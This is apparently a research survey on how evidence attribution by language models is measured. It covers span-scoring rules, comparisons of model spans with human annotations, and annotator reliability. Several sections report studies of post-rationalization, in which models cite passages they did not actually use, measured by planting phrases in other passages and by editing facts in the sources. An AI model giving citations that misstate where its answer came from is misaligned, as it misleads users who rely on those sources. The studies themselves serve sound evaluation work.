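Annotators who choose the same statement of a fact may still mark different amounts of text around it. Suppose three people mark evidence for the designer claim. The first marks sentences 2 and 3. The second also marks sentence 1 because it identifies the bridge. The third marks sentence 3 but only the words "Ada Pell designed it" from sentence 2. All three found the same core evidence, but their marks are 102, 163 and 62 characters long, and the overlap F1 for any two of them ranges from 0.55 to 0.77. The fragment of sentence 1 that left out the year scored higher, at 0.82, even though it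 was insufficient evidence.

James and colleagues found that this kind of variation caused most of the disagreements among the eight models in RIGOURATE. A paper often contained several valid passages, and some models selected only a few of them, while others added weaker or more indirect evidence.

The instructions left room for this because they covered sentences that gave evidence for the claim or "relevant context" without specifying how much context was enough. The researchers also told the models to exclude sentences that merely repeated or paraphrased the claim. They wanted to know whether authors exaggerate in their abstracts and introductions, and repeating an exaggeration in the conclusion does not support it. But for someone tracing a statement to its source, a near-repetition is often the best evidence. Which passages count as equivalent therefore depends on the purpose of the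 annotation.

James and colleagues settled the differences by majority vote. To test the result, they removed one model at a time and compared the new majority with the original one. For text, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.75 and 0.99. The two majorities share most of their votes, so high agreement is expected and is weak evidence that the individual models agreed on boundaries. Voting also keeps only one version of each span, so a method that later chose a shorter but sufficient version would score lower.

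A more lenient scoring rule can allow for such differences. *DocScope* gives a judge model the predicted and gold regions of a page and tells it to accept any prediction that contains the gold evidence, however large the prediction is. If the gold region is one cell of a table, a box around the whole table gets full credit. This rule avoids disputes about boundaries but does little to discourage oversized boxes. Precision depends on the number of boxes, not their size, so a single box around an entire page could score 100% even if the gold region is only one paragraph.

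### Accepting more than one answer

The table below shows the opening claim scored under five rules. Scoring is by whole sentence, and the figures are F1 except in the last column.

| Sentences marked | Gold is 1 only | Gold is 1 and 5 together | Gold is either 1 or 5, closest match | Credit for equivalent evidence | Contains a sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
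| 5 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 and 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Yes |
| All five | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.57 | Yes |

If sentence 5 is added to the gold annotation, the annotation also has to record that the two sentences are interchangeable. Otherwise the metric requires both, and a model that marks only one loses a third of its score even though that sentence gives the reader all the evidence needed. Whoever designs the metric must then decide whether to penalise a model for marking both. The closest-match rule does, which suits short citations, but the rule that Yuan and colleagues used does not.

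*The Missing Complement* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to record such alternatives. Its benchmark covers 500 points at which a program that repairs software needs more information from the code. For each point, annotators listed the separate requirements and the pieces of code that could meet each one. A selection of code is complete only if it meets every requirement, and 124 of the 500 points had more than one complete selection.

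In the same notation, the full answer about the Marden footbridge requires (1 or 5) and 2 and 3, so the complete sets are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 5}. Feng and colleagues discourage systems from returning too many pieces by counting only the first few.

These lists are useful only if they are reasonably complete, which requires someone to search the whole source. Deng and colleagues extended FEVER's training annotations by adding sentences that at least two of three models identified as evidence. A Llama model trained on the original annotations found 42% of the gold evidence for a set of scientific claims, while one trained on the extended annotations found 73%, with only slightly lower precision. But on FEVER itself, precision fell from 78% to 72%. The added sentences may have taught the model to mark irrelevant text, or to mark valid evidence that FEVER's test annotations leave out.

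Another remedy is to credit any selection that contains a sufficient set, as FEVER's official score does. This rightly credits a model that chooses sentence 5, but it also credits one that marks everything, as the last column of the table shows. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* that systems can exploit the score because it does not penalise them for returning evidence when there is none to find. For their own dataset, they asked annotators to mark all the evidence in each section of a Wikipedia article and scored systems by F1. F1 penalises excess sentences, but for full marks a system has to return every sentence that states the fact, which is the same problem as in the table's second column of scores.

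The remaining option is to ask a person or a model whether the marked text is sufficient, without comparing it to gold spans. This handles both repeated facts and differences in span boundaries, but it still needs a limit on the length of the marked text, and the results depend on the judge. Yuan and colleagues had two small open models decide which MMDocRAG passages and images established each fact, then compared the models' decisions with the human reviewers' labels.

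| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers and quoted phrases | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Claude, following the full annotation procedure | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Neither small model came within 0.05 of Claude on both measures, the standard the researchers had set in advance. Qwen missed 24 of the 49 copies Claude found in a different medium from the gold evidence, and InternVL3 missed 13. Larger judges may do better. String matching did worst because a figure such as "41%" can occur many times with different meanings.

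A judge also has to notice when two similar statements are about different things. Thorne and colleagues give the example of a claim that the legal drinking age is 18, which a passage about Britain supports and a passage about the United States refutes. In their dataset, 15% of claims had both supporting and refuting sections, often because the answer depended on place or time.

Benchmark builders can reduce the work by judging only the citations outside the gold annotation, starting with those that many systems share. In MMDocRAG, 30% of the non-gold passages and images cited by at least half of the 91 systems were valid evidence, compared with 0.4% of those cited by fewer than a quarter.

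## Whether the cited passage is the one the model used

The source of an answer can mean either the text that supports it or the text that caused the model to write it. Worledge and colleagues call these corroborative and contributive attribution. If two models write the same sentence, the same passages corroborate it, even if one model got the fact from its input and the other from its training.

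*ContextCite* (2024) applies the distinction to passages in the prompt and points out that a passage can cause a statement without supporting it. For example, a model might misread sentence 2 of the Marden source and write that the footbridge opened in the mid-1920s, which nothing in the source supports.

In the opposite case, which is harder to notice, the model cites a passage that supports its answer but that it did not use. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the documents states that it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" from its training data, then cites the document because it matches. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. If the model had taken the answer from the document, the output would look exactly the same.

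The example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (December 2024), which calls this behaviour *post-rationalization*. The general distinction was older, but this paper applied it to the citations that models write. It defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

Whether a model used the passage it cites matters when the document changes. If an airline shortens its refund period from 90 days to 30, a model that reads the policy will give the new period, but one that relies on memory may still write 90 days and cite the new policy.

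### Planting words in another passage

To look for post-rationalization, the 2024 paper tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and received five retrieved passages with each one.

The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four words such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They asked the question again and counted how often the model cited the altered passage for that phrase. A bare phrase gives no evidence for a claim, so they treated these citations as a sign that the model was matching words.

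When the altered passage was chosen at random, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else, and 57% when it had judged the passage relevant but had not cited it. These figures cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

The widely quoted figure of "up to 57%" is therefore the rate at which one model wrongly cited a passage containing a planted phrase, in the condition most likely to produce this error. It is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have added a citation to the altered passage while keeping the original one.

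### A reproduction with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They required the model to give exactly one citation per sentence, and they planted four consecutive words from its answer.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

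The reproduction adds a control, a second run without the planted words, to find out how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

In the main test, the control rate is zero by design. The researchers planted words only in passages the model had not cited for the claim. The model always gives the same output for the same prompt, so removing the words restores the original answer. When the researchers swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, the control rate was 0.2%.

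The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The researchers selected only passages with citations, so without planting, 100% were cited somewhere in the answer. The 79% to 90% rate after planting is therefore not evidence that planting caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim in question, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%.

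The table gives the results of the main test as percentages of claims. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages. The last three columns show results for search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model.

| Dataset | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
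| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the original model's rate on the Wikipedia datasets as about one citation in seven. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is closer to one in eight when QAMPARI is included.

The three agents had learned through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. This training did not measurably lower the rate. The rate fell by no more than 1.6 points for any agent on any dataset, and the only statistically significant change was an increase for R-Search on RAGTruth. This makes sense because none of the rewards depended on citing the right passage.

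The study could have missed a modest improvement because it could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, which is half the original rate on Natural Questions. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own search, so the agents might cite differently in normal use.

It is also unclear what the test detects. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in a passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. A misplaced citation does not establish that the answer came from memory either, because the model could have read in the Ledger article that Ledger played the Joker and then cited the wrong passage.

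### Why the rates differ

The control cannot explain the drop from 57% to 14%, because it subtracts nothing in the main test. Different counting methods explain some of the drop. The 2024 experiment left out answers in which the phrase did not reappear, while the reproduction counted every claim. In the reproduction's control runs, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers. If the share was similar after planting, leaving out answers without the words would raise the reproduction's 14% to at most about 23%.

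The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the experiments. The rule of one citation per sentence probably lowered the rate, since a model had to abandon its original citation to cite the altered passage. The models, the planted phrases and the search methods also differed. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Changing the facts in the source

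*Cited but Unused* tests more directly whether an answer came from memory. The researchers took a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it to a false one throughout the passages, and asked the model the same question again. If the model repeated the false number, it had followed the passages. If it gave the original number, it had relied on memory.

In one example, the edited passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still wrote 1977, the true year, and cited three of those passages.

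Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the tested claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims still had citations, about the same share as claims that followed the passages. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but the study did not test much larger models.

These rates depend heavily on how the passages are edited. The 7-billion-parameter model relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and for 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Relying on memory to reject an absurd date is also reasonable. An early version of the test left the true date visible to the model in some passage titles, which raised the model's rate from 8.2% to 18.7%.

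The same model may also rely on a passage even when it can answer from memory. It could give 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but when shown the edited passages, it followed them for 191 of those 220.

Entailment models could not separate remembered claims from the others better than chance. The paper's explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. In ordinary use, a support check could not detect this, but the explanation does not fit this experiment, because the edited passages contradicted the remembered numbers. A better checker should have detected the contradiction, so the result partly reflects weak entailment models.

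There is less evidence about newer models. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 search results that included two pages supporting the same fact. When one page had headings and lists instead of continuous prose, the model cited it 0.5 more times per answer on average. The experiment could not determine whether formatting made the model more likely to cite the page at all. It measured which page the model cited, and the model may have relied on either page, both or neither.

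### Inside a model that cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the calculations behind a citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated document. Its instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant.

The researchers used *activation patching*, which copies some of a model's internal values from one run into another to see what changes. They measured the model's preference for citing as the logit of an opening bracket, which starts a citation, minus the logit of a full stop. The effect of a patch is then

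score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

where each term is the preference in that run. Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying one component's values into the second run raises the preference to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so that component restores half of the difference.

No single component controlled whether the model cited the document. In the early layers, the model seemed to mark that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Middle layers passed this signal on, and later layers made the citation's opening bracket more likely. Changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or stop the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences.

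This suggests the model cites a document largely because the names match, which would help explain why planted words attract citations. But the relevant document named Uganda and gave the answer, while the unrelated one did neither. A document that names Uganda but not its capital would test the explanation more directly.

It is also uncertain whether citing and answering are separate processes. Strengthening the components involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers to the simple questions, but on harder questions with several documents it also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. Van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produces its answers, and they studied only one fairly small model, mostly with one short document at a time.

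In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained small classifiers to detect from a model's hidden states whether it had remembered a name or read it in a passage. The classifiers reached an F1 of up to 0.96. Each training example had only one available source for the name, because the researchers removed the name from the passage if the model knew it and left it in if the model did not.

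In ordinary use, a fact is often in both the cited passage and the model's training data. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared hidden states with and without a passage to detect whether the passage was likely in the training data. Their method worked fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95, but they stress that it cannot establish which source a particular answer used. Removal tests have the same difficulty. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, four such methods did little better than guessing at distinguishing passages the model had already learned from new ones.

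### What human annotators can judge

Annotators see only the answer and its source, so in the Berlin example, a careful annotator would mark Document 1 whether the model had read the answer there or remembered it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgements and gold labels should play no part in measuring how faithful an explanation is to the way a model reached its decision. Their reason is that people who could already see how the model decided would not need an explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is.

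Human-annotated spans can therefore show whether a cited passage supports a claim, but not whether the model used that passage. Suppose a model takes the Marden footbridge's opening year from sentence 5, but the gold annotation contains only sentence 1. Citing sentence 5 would be faithful but score zero, and citing sentence 1 would get full marks even though the model did not use it. If the annotation accepts either sentence, both citations get full marks, but the score still does not measure which one the model used. More annotators or clearer instructions would not change this.

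When an experiment makes a passage contradict the model's memory, people can help judge which one the model used. For *Cited but Unused*, three graduate students read 120 answers alongside the edited passages and decided where each answer came from. Individually, they agreed with the automatic labels 77% to 82% of the time. In 18 of the 20 cases where the majority disagreed with the label, the majority chose memory even though the model had repeated the false number from the passages. In 15 of those 18 cases, the model had also written that the number looked wrong. Annotators don't have these clues when a passage agrees with what the model remembers.

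## How closely models' spans match human ones

Human annotators cannot tell which passage a model used, but comparing their spans with the model's can show whether it picks out the same evidence a person would. The few studies that measure this directly use different tasks and calculate overlap differently, so a score of 50 in one may reflect better performance than a score of 60 in another.

### Models and annotators on the same texts

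Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, compared models with people on 186 claims, each paired with a relevant text. The claims came from Czech and Slovak comments under online news articles. For each pair, two people from a pool of eight paid non-experts highlighted the smallest part of the text that supported the claim. Sixteen open models, with 4 billion to 685 billion parameters, received the original comment as well as the claim and text, and had to copy out the shortest supporting passages.

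Models often change the words they copy. The researchers excluded invalid outputs, such as quotations that did not appear in the text. Larger models generally did better. Mixtral had the highest rate of invalid outputs, at 61.8%, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest.

To score the valid outputs, Jarolím and colleagues removed common words and calculated F1 from the rest. A program paired the spans from two annotations so that each span had at most one partner and the total F1 was as high as possible, then averaged the F1 of the pairs. The two sets of human annotations scored 48 against each other. The best models, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, scored 56 and 55 against one of the human sets. Much larger models did no better. Marking only the phrases that a text shared with the claim scored below 18.

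These results do not establish that the models were better than the annotators. The models' scores cover only the pairs for which they gave valid output, which Jarolím and colleagues warn may be the easier ones. If invalid outputs counted as zero, a model that scored 56 would drop below 48 once more than about 14% of its outputs were invalid.

The scoring rule also does not penalize missing spans. Suppose an annotator marks sentences 2 and 3 as evidence that the Marden footbridge's designer trained in Vienna, and a model marks only sentence 3. The program matches sentence 3 with itself and ignores sentence 2, so the model gets a full score even though its evidence is insufficient. An ordinary F1 score based on character overlap would be 0.58. The researchers chose this rule because they had not asked anyone to find all the evidence. They also applied it when comparing humans with each other,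 so it may have raised every score.

The two human sets also differed in style. The annotators used a different highlighting tool for each set, and every model agreed more closely with the same set. A model can match two people better than they match each other without being more accurate than either. In the earlier example of three people marking evidence for the designer claim, the two who differed most had an F1 of 0.55 with each other, but the third scored 0.77 with one and 0.76 with the other.

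### The right document but the wrong words

A model that cites sources for its answers has to choose both a document and the words within it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* scored these two choices separately. Its method, FullCite, requires a model to follow each claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation. The researchers tested two fairly small models on questions that were general (ASQA), biomedical (BioASQ) or drawn from 32 fields of expertise (ExpertQA).

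The table gives F1 for the cited documents and for the quotations. In the "repaired" version, a program replaced each inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document, if one was similar enough. It also made the model try again, up to three times, when its citations were invalid.

| Model and method | ASQA document | ASQA quotation | BioASQ document | BioASQ quotation | ExpertQA document | ExpertQA quotation |
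|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, repaired | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 | 53.9 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompt only | 18.2 | 12.4 | 36.6 | 28.8 | 42.2 | 16.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, repaired | 53.2 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 20.9 | 44.2 | 30.1 |

The quotation score was lower than the document score in every case. Repair and retries raised Qwen's quotation scores sharply, so many of its failures were copying or formatting errors, but a gap remained. The gap also depends on how hard it is to choose a document. The ASQA questions came with only 1.6 documents on average, so a model could often find the right one easily. The BioASQ questions came with five, and 81.8% of the citations went to the first two.

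A simpler method did better than either model on ASQA. Gemma wrote an answer without citations, and a search program then found the most similar sentences in the documents. This method's quotation score was 75.1 on ASQA but only 16.8 on BioASQ.

The references for these scores were only partly human. BioASQ already had marked evidence, but for the other two datasets GPT-5.4-mini extracted the evidence and the researchers reviewed it by hand. They also removed several hundred examples whose documents contained no explicit evidence. To check the procedure, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on BioASQ and compared its spans with the existing ones. The F1 for shared tokens was 85%, far above the scores of the two models in the table. But GPT-5.4-mini had an easier task, because it only had to extract evidence from the right documents, not write an answer with citations in a fixed format.

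Some quotations that missed the reference spans may still have been good evidence, but comparison with a single set of spans cannot credit them. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, gave the citations high average scores for support under all three FullCite methods. But the paper warns that a model writes each claim together with its quotation, which makes the two similar whether or not the source supports the claim.

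### Relevant text that is not evidence

Models also mark passages that are on the right subject but contain no evidence. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested this with model-generated search queries about language technology research. A search system returned five sections of research papers for each query. Researchers in the field, who all co-wrote the paper, annotated the results for 20 queries, a total of 100 query-section pairs. They found 78 relevant spans in 47 of the sections and none in the other 53.

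The amount of relevant text varied widely. For a query about when a parser should treat two sequences as equivalent, the annotators marked one 92-character sentence in a section of 4,700 characters. In another section, they marked 1,447 of 1,902 characters. Recski and colleagues acknowledge that choosing reliably might require an expert on parsing.

The table gives the percentage scores for shared words over all 100 sections. The "longer passages" prompt encouraged models to select more text.

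| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, standard prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Small, longer passages | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B), longer passages | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| GLM-5, standard prompt | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Trained classifier (150 million parameters) | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |

Similar F1 scores can come from very different choices of text. The two Mistral rows have nearly the same F1, but with the second prompt the model found much more of the relevant text and also marked much more irrelevant text.

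The small classifier had the highest F1 because of its precision, even though its training labels came from Qwen 3.6, which scored 46.7 with the same prompt. It marked nothing in 60 of the 100 sections, compared with 35 for Mistral with the second prompt. One query was for the number of training examples in a reduced dataset for detecting hate speech. The search returned a section with many statistics about a hate-speech dataset but nothing about reducing it. The classifier correctly marked nothing, but GLM-5 and three other configurations marked irrelevant text.

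The classifier's five-point lead over GLM-5 is uncertain because the test had only 100 pairs. The researchers also compared several settings of the classifier on those pairs, which may have raised its score a little. They did not measure agreement between annotators, so it is unclear how far any of these scores falls below what a second person would get.

In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a similar error in a tool that helps readers check AI-written answers about science. The tool uses GPT-5.1 to split an answer into claims, extract passages from the cited papers and label each passage as supporting or contradicting the claim. A PhD student judged the 113 passages the researchers had prepared for a user study.

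The main result was that the student apparently agreed with 73.5% of GPT-5.1's supporting labels, or 75 of 102. Kambhamettu and colleagues instead describe the percentage as the share of passages the student judged supporting that GPT-5.1 had also labelled as supporting, but their other figures imply the first reading. Of the other 27 passages, 25 were broadly relevant to the claim but gave no specific evidence. The student accepted every passage that GPT-5.1 had labelled as contradicting.

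GPT-5.1 was less reliable at recognising whether a paper presented its own evidence or cited someone else's. The student found that only 46.8% of the passages the model labelled as supporting a claim through another source actually referred to another source. The student saw only the passages that GPT-5.1 had extracted, so the check cannot measure how much evidence the model missed.

### Pages with tables and figures

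In a document with a visual layout, a model can draw a box around the evidence instead of copying it. Researchers usually compare boxes by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. If two boxes are the same size, the overlap must cover two thirds of each box to reach 0.5, a common threshold for a match.

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, which averaged 41 pages. For each answer, a model had to draw boxes around complete paragraphs, tables or figures. The table shows five of the models' scores out of 100. Page and box recall are the shares of the reference pages and boxes that a model found.

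| Model | Answer score | Page recall | Box recall | Answer and evidence both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |

The last column can exceed box recall because it also includes boxes that miss the reference but that a judge model rates as strongly supporting the answer.

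The first four models answered about equally well but differed greatly in how often they found the evidence. One question asked for the hourly rates in a contract's optional renewal years. GPT-5.4 gave all the rates correctly but cited a different price table, which listed $145 where the correct rate was $170.

Ma and colleagues argue that such failures come from citing the wrong evidence, not from drawing boxes badly. Only 1% to 5% of each model's failures involved an imprecise box around the right element. Between 35% and 52% involved the wrong page or element, and in the rest the answer was wrong.

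This breakdown probably understates errors in drawing boxes. If a model chooses the right paragraph but places its box too low, the box may land on the next paragraph and count as the wrong element. In one example, some of Qwen3-VL-235B's boxes were blank or incomplete, which suggests the model misplaced them. When the researchers halved the number of pixels in the page images, that model's joint score fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Most open models received reduced images and the Gemini models received the original PDF files, so part of the gap between them may reflect input quality.

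People did not draw the reference boxes in *CiteVQA* either. A model collected possible evidence for each question, and a program then hid one piece at a time to find which pieces a strong model needed to answer. Experts rated the evidence for 200 questions at 4.91 out of 5, but they were rating existing boxes rather than drawing their own. Ma and colleagues avoided human boxes partly because people had drawn boxes of very different sizes for an earlier dataset, with an IoU of only 0.50.

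*DocAttriBench* compares automatically selected parts of a page with those marked by people. Its method divides the page into elements such as paragraphs and tables, then selects the one whose removal makes the answer least likely. Three annotators marked every valid element for 100 sampled questions from each source dataset. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model scored the elements, the method's choice matched one of the annotators' elements for 58% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset.

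The researchers then discarded questions for which the best element had a low score or only a narrow lead over the next. The match with the human annotations rose to between 88% and 97%. When answers the annotators considered invented were counted as errors, the range was 78% to 92%. The 7-billion-parameter model used to build the published dataset gave broadly similar results.

These high figures apply to an easier version of the task. The model only had to rank existing elements, and the filter removed many questions whose evidence was repeated or spread over several places.

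Models did much worse when they had to write the coordinates of the box. Given a question and its correct answer, the same 32-billion-parameter model had an average box F1 of 25.5 over seven datasets. The best general model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 46.8. This test used the machine-made reference and a different measure, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the large gap suggests that writing coordinates is a large part of the difficulty.

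Fine-tuning on *DocAttriBench* raised an 8-billion-parameter InternVL model's score from 18.4 to 68.1. Some of that gain may come from learning the dataset's conventions for box size and shape, since the same method produced the training and test labels.

### Following evidence through several agents

Some systems divide research among several *agents*, which are models with separate tasks. One agent may search the web, another may take notes, and an *orchestrator* may write the final report. The evidence for a statement then passes through several intermediate texts, and any agent can distort it or lose its citation.

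*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find where such errors begin. For each sentence an agent writes, GPT-5-mini copies out every supporting span from the text the agent received. A program checks that the spans are copied word for word, and GPT-5-mini then judges whether they fully support the sentence. If they do, further steps check whether the agent kept the necessary citations.

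To test the method, graduate students classified 50 sentences from Nvidia's AI-Q system by type of error and recorded the text they relied on. Two students worked on each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The method chose the same supporting sentences as the students in 75% of the relevant cases. It gave the same error label in 76% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62.

The two students agreed with a kappa of 0.71 before the third intervened. That figure covers only the error labels, so it does not measure how often two people would choose the same supporting sentences.

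An accuracy of 75% is a bigger limitation when the method has to trace a statement back through several agents. If errors at each step were independent, the method would get two steps in a row right 56% of the time, and three steps 42%. However, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, which is only one step back.

### What the scores have in common

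Most of these tests require a model both to choose the evidence and to point to it in the required form. Models matched people most closely when the task involved little pointing, such as ranking existing parts of a page. Where researchers scored broad and exact locations separately, models found the right document or page more often than the right words or box.

Human references were also small or indirect. Only Jarolím and colleagues compared two people's spans with each other as well as with the models' spans. For the other scores, no one measured human performance on the same items.

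| Study | Source of the reference or check | Main models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Jarolím and colleagues | Two annotators for each of 186 pairs | Open models up to Qwen3 and gpt-oss |
| *Explicit Evidence Grounding* | Existing annotations, or GPT-5.4-mini with human review | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B |
| Recski and colleagues | The paper's authors, 100 pairs | GLM-5, Qwen 3.6, Mistral Small, Nemotron |
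| Kambhamettu and colleagues | One judge, 113 passages | GPT-5.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | Models, with experts rating 200 examples | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and 18 others |
| *DocAttriBench* | A model, with human boxes for samples | Open models up to Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Graduate students, 50 sentences | GPT-5-mini |

None of these studies tested the strongest public models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) or any earlier Claude model. Older models' scores are probably a poor guide to current ones, because this ability has improved quickly. In *CiteVQA*, box recall was 27.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although their answer scores differed by only four points. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, box recall rose from 18.2 to 31.0, and the share of questions with both the answer and the evidence right rose from 33.7% to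 59.0%.

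## How consistent and how correct human annotators are

Human annotators can be consistent without being correct. *Consistency* is how often independent annotators give the same result, and *correctness* is how often that result is right. Studies usually report only consistency, because measuring correctness requires someone else to decide the right answer.

### A careful procedure

Rashkin and colleagues, who defined the "according to" test, trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, to apply it. The annotators had no background in linguistics and learned the task from written guidelines. They judged text that models had written in conversations, news summaries and descriptions of tables.

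The guidelines turn the formal definition into a two-stage task. An annotator first sees the model's answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether the answer is clear. If it is, the annotator sees the source and decides whether it supports everything in the answer. Hiding the source at first matters because readers tend to fill in missing context without noticing. Someone who had just read about the Marden footbridge would understand "It opened in 1931" even if nothing in the answer explained what "it" was. Annotators can also flag an item as impossible to judge, for example because the text is corrupted or the source requires expert knowledge.

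Training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which annotators had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers used these justifications to find common misunderstandings, then revised the guidelines. They also inspected some of the later ratings and ruled on cases that the annotators found difficult. When a kind of difficulty kept coming up, they added it to the guidelines.

A project lead on the annotation team also rechecked samples of finished work. For summaries, the quality score rose from 67% in the first batch to 100% from the fourth batch onwards, although the first sample contained only about five ratings. The lead checked a much larger share of the table descriptions, about a quarter, which scored 96%. Rashkin and colleagues consider that figure the most representative.

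Some projects add a qualification test. Kasner and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, to mark errors in texts such as weather forecasts that models had written from data. After a tutorial, 230 workers marked errors in five texts, and only the 50 whose F1 against the researchers' own marks was above 0.5 qualified. The seven researchers had an average F1 of only 0.444 with one another on the 12 texts from which the test came, so the test may have selected partly for workers who shared the researchers' way of marking errors.

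The remaining steps are independent double marking and *adjudication*, in which another person settles the annotators' differences. In *The TechQA Dataset*, Chakravarti, Castelli and colleagues (2019) used both to mark passages in IBM's technical documents that answered software users' questions. Two annotators worked on each question without knowing that anyone else had it. A researcher then chose between their answers, shortened a span if necessary, or occasionally rejected the answer.

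Rashkin and colleagues collected five ratings for each item and used the majority. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if the annotators all misread unclear guidelines in the same way, voting doesn't correct the error, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### How well the AIS annotators agreed

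The table gives the agreement among Rashkin and colleagues' annotators. The last column is the percentage of pairs of ratings that were the same.

| Text judged | Is it clear? (alpha) | Is it supported? (alpha) | Is it supported? (same rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in conversations (QReCC) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 89% |
| Answers in conversations (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 88% |
| News summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 | 89% |
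| Descriptions of tables | 0.84 | 0.74 | 92% |

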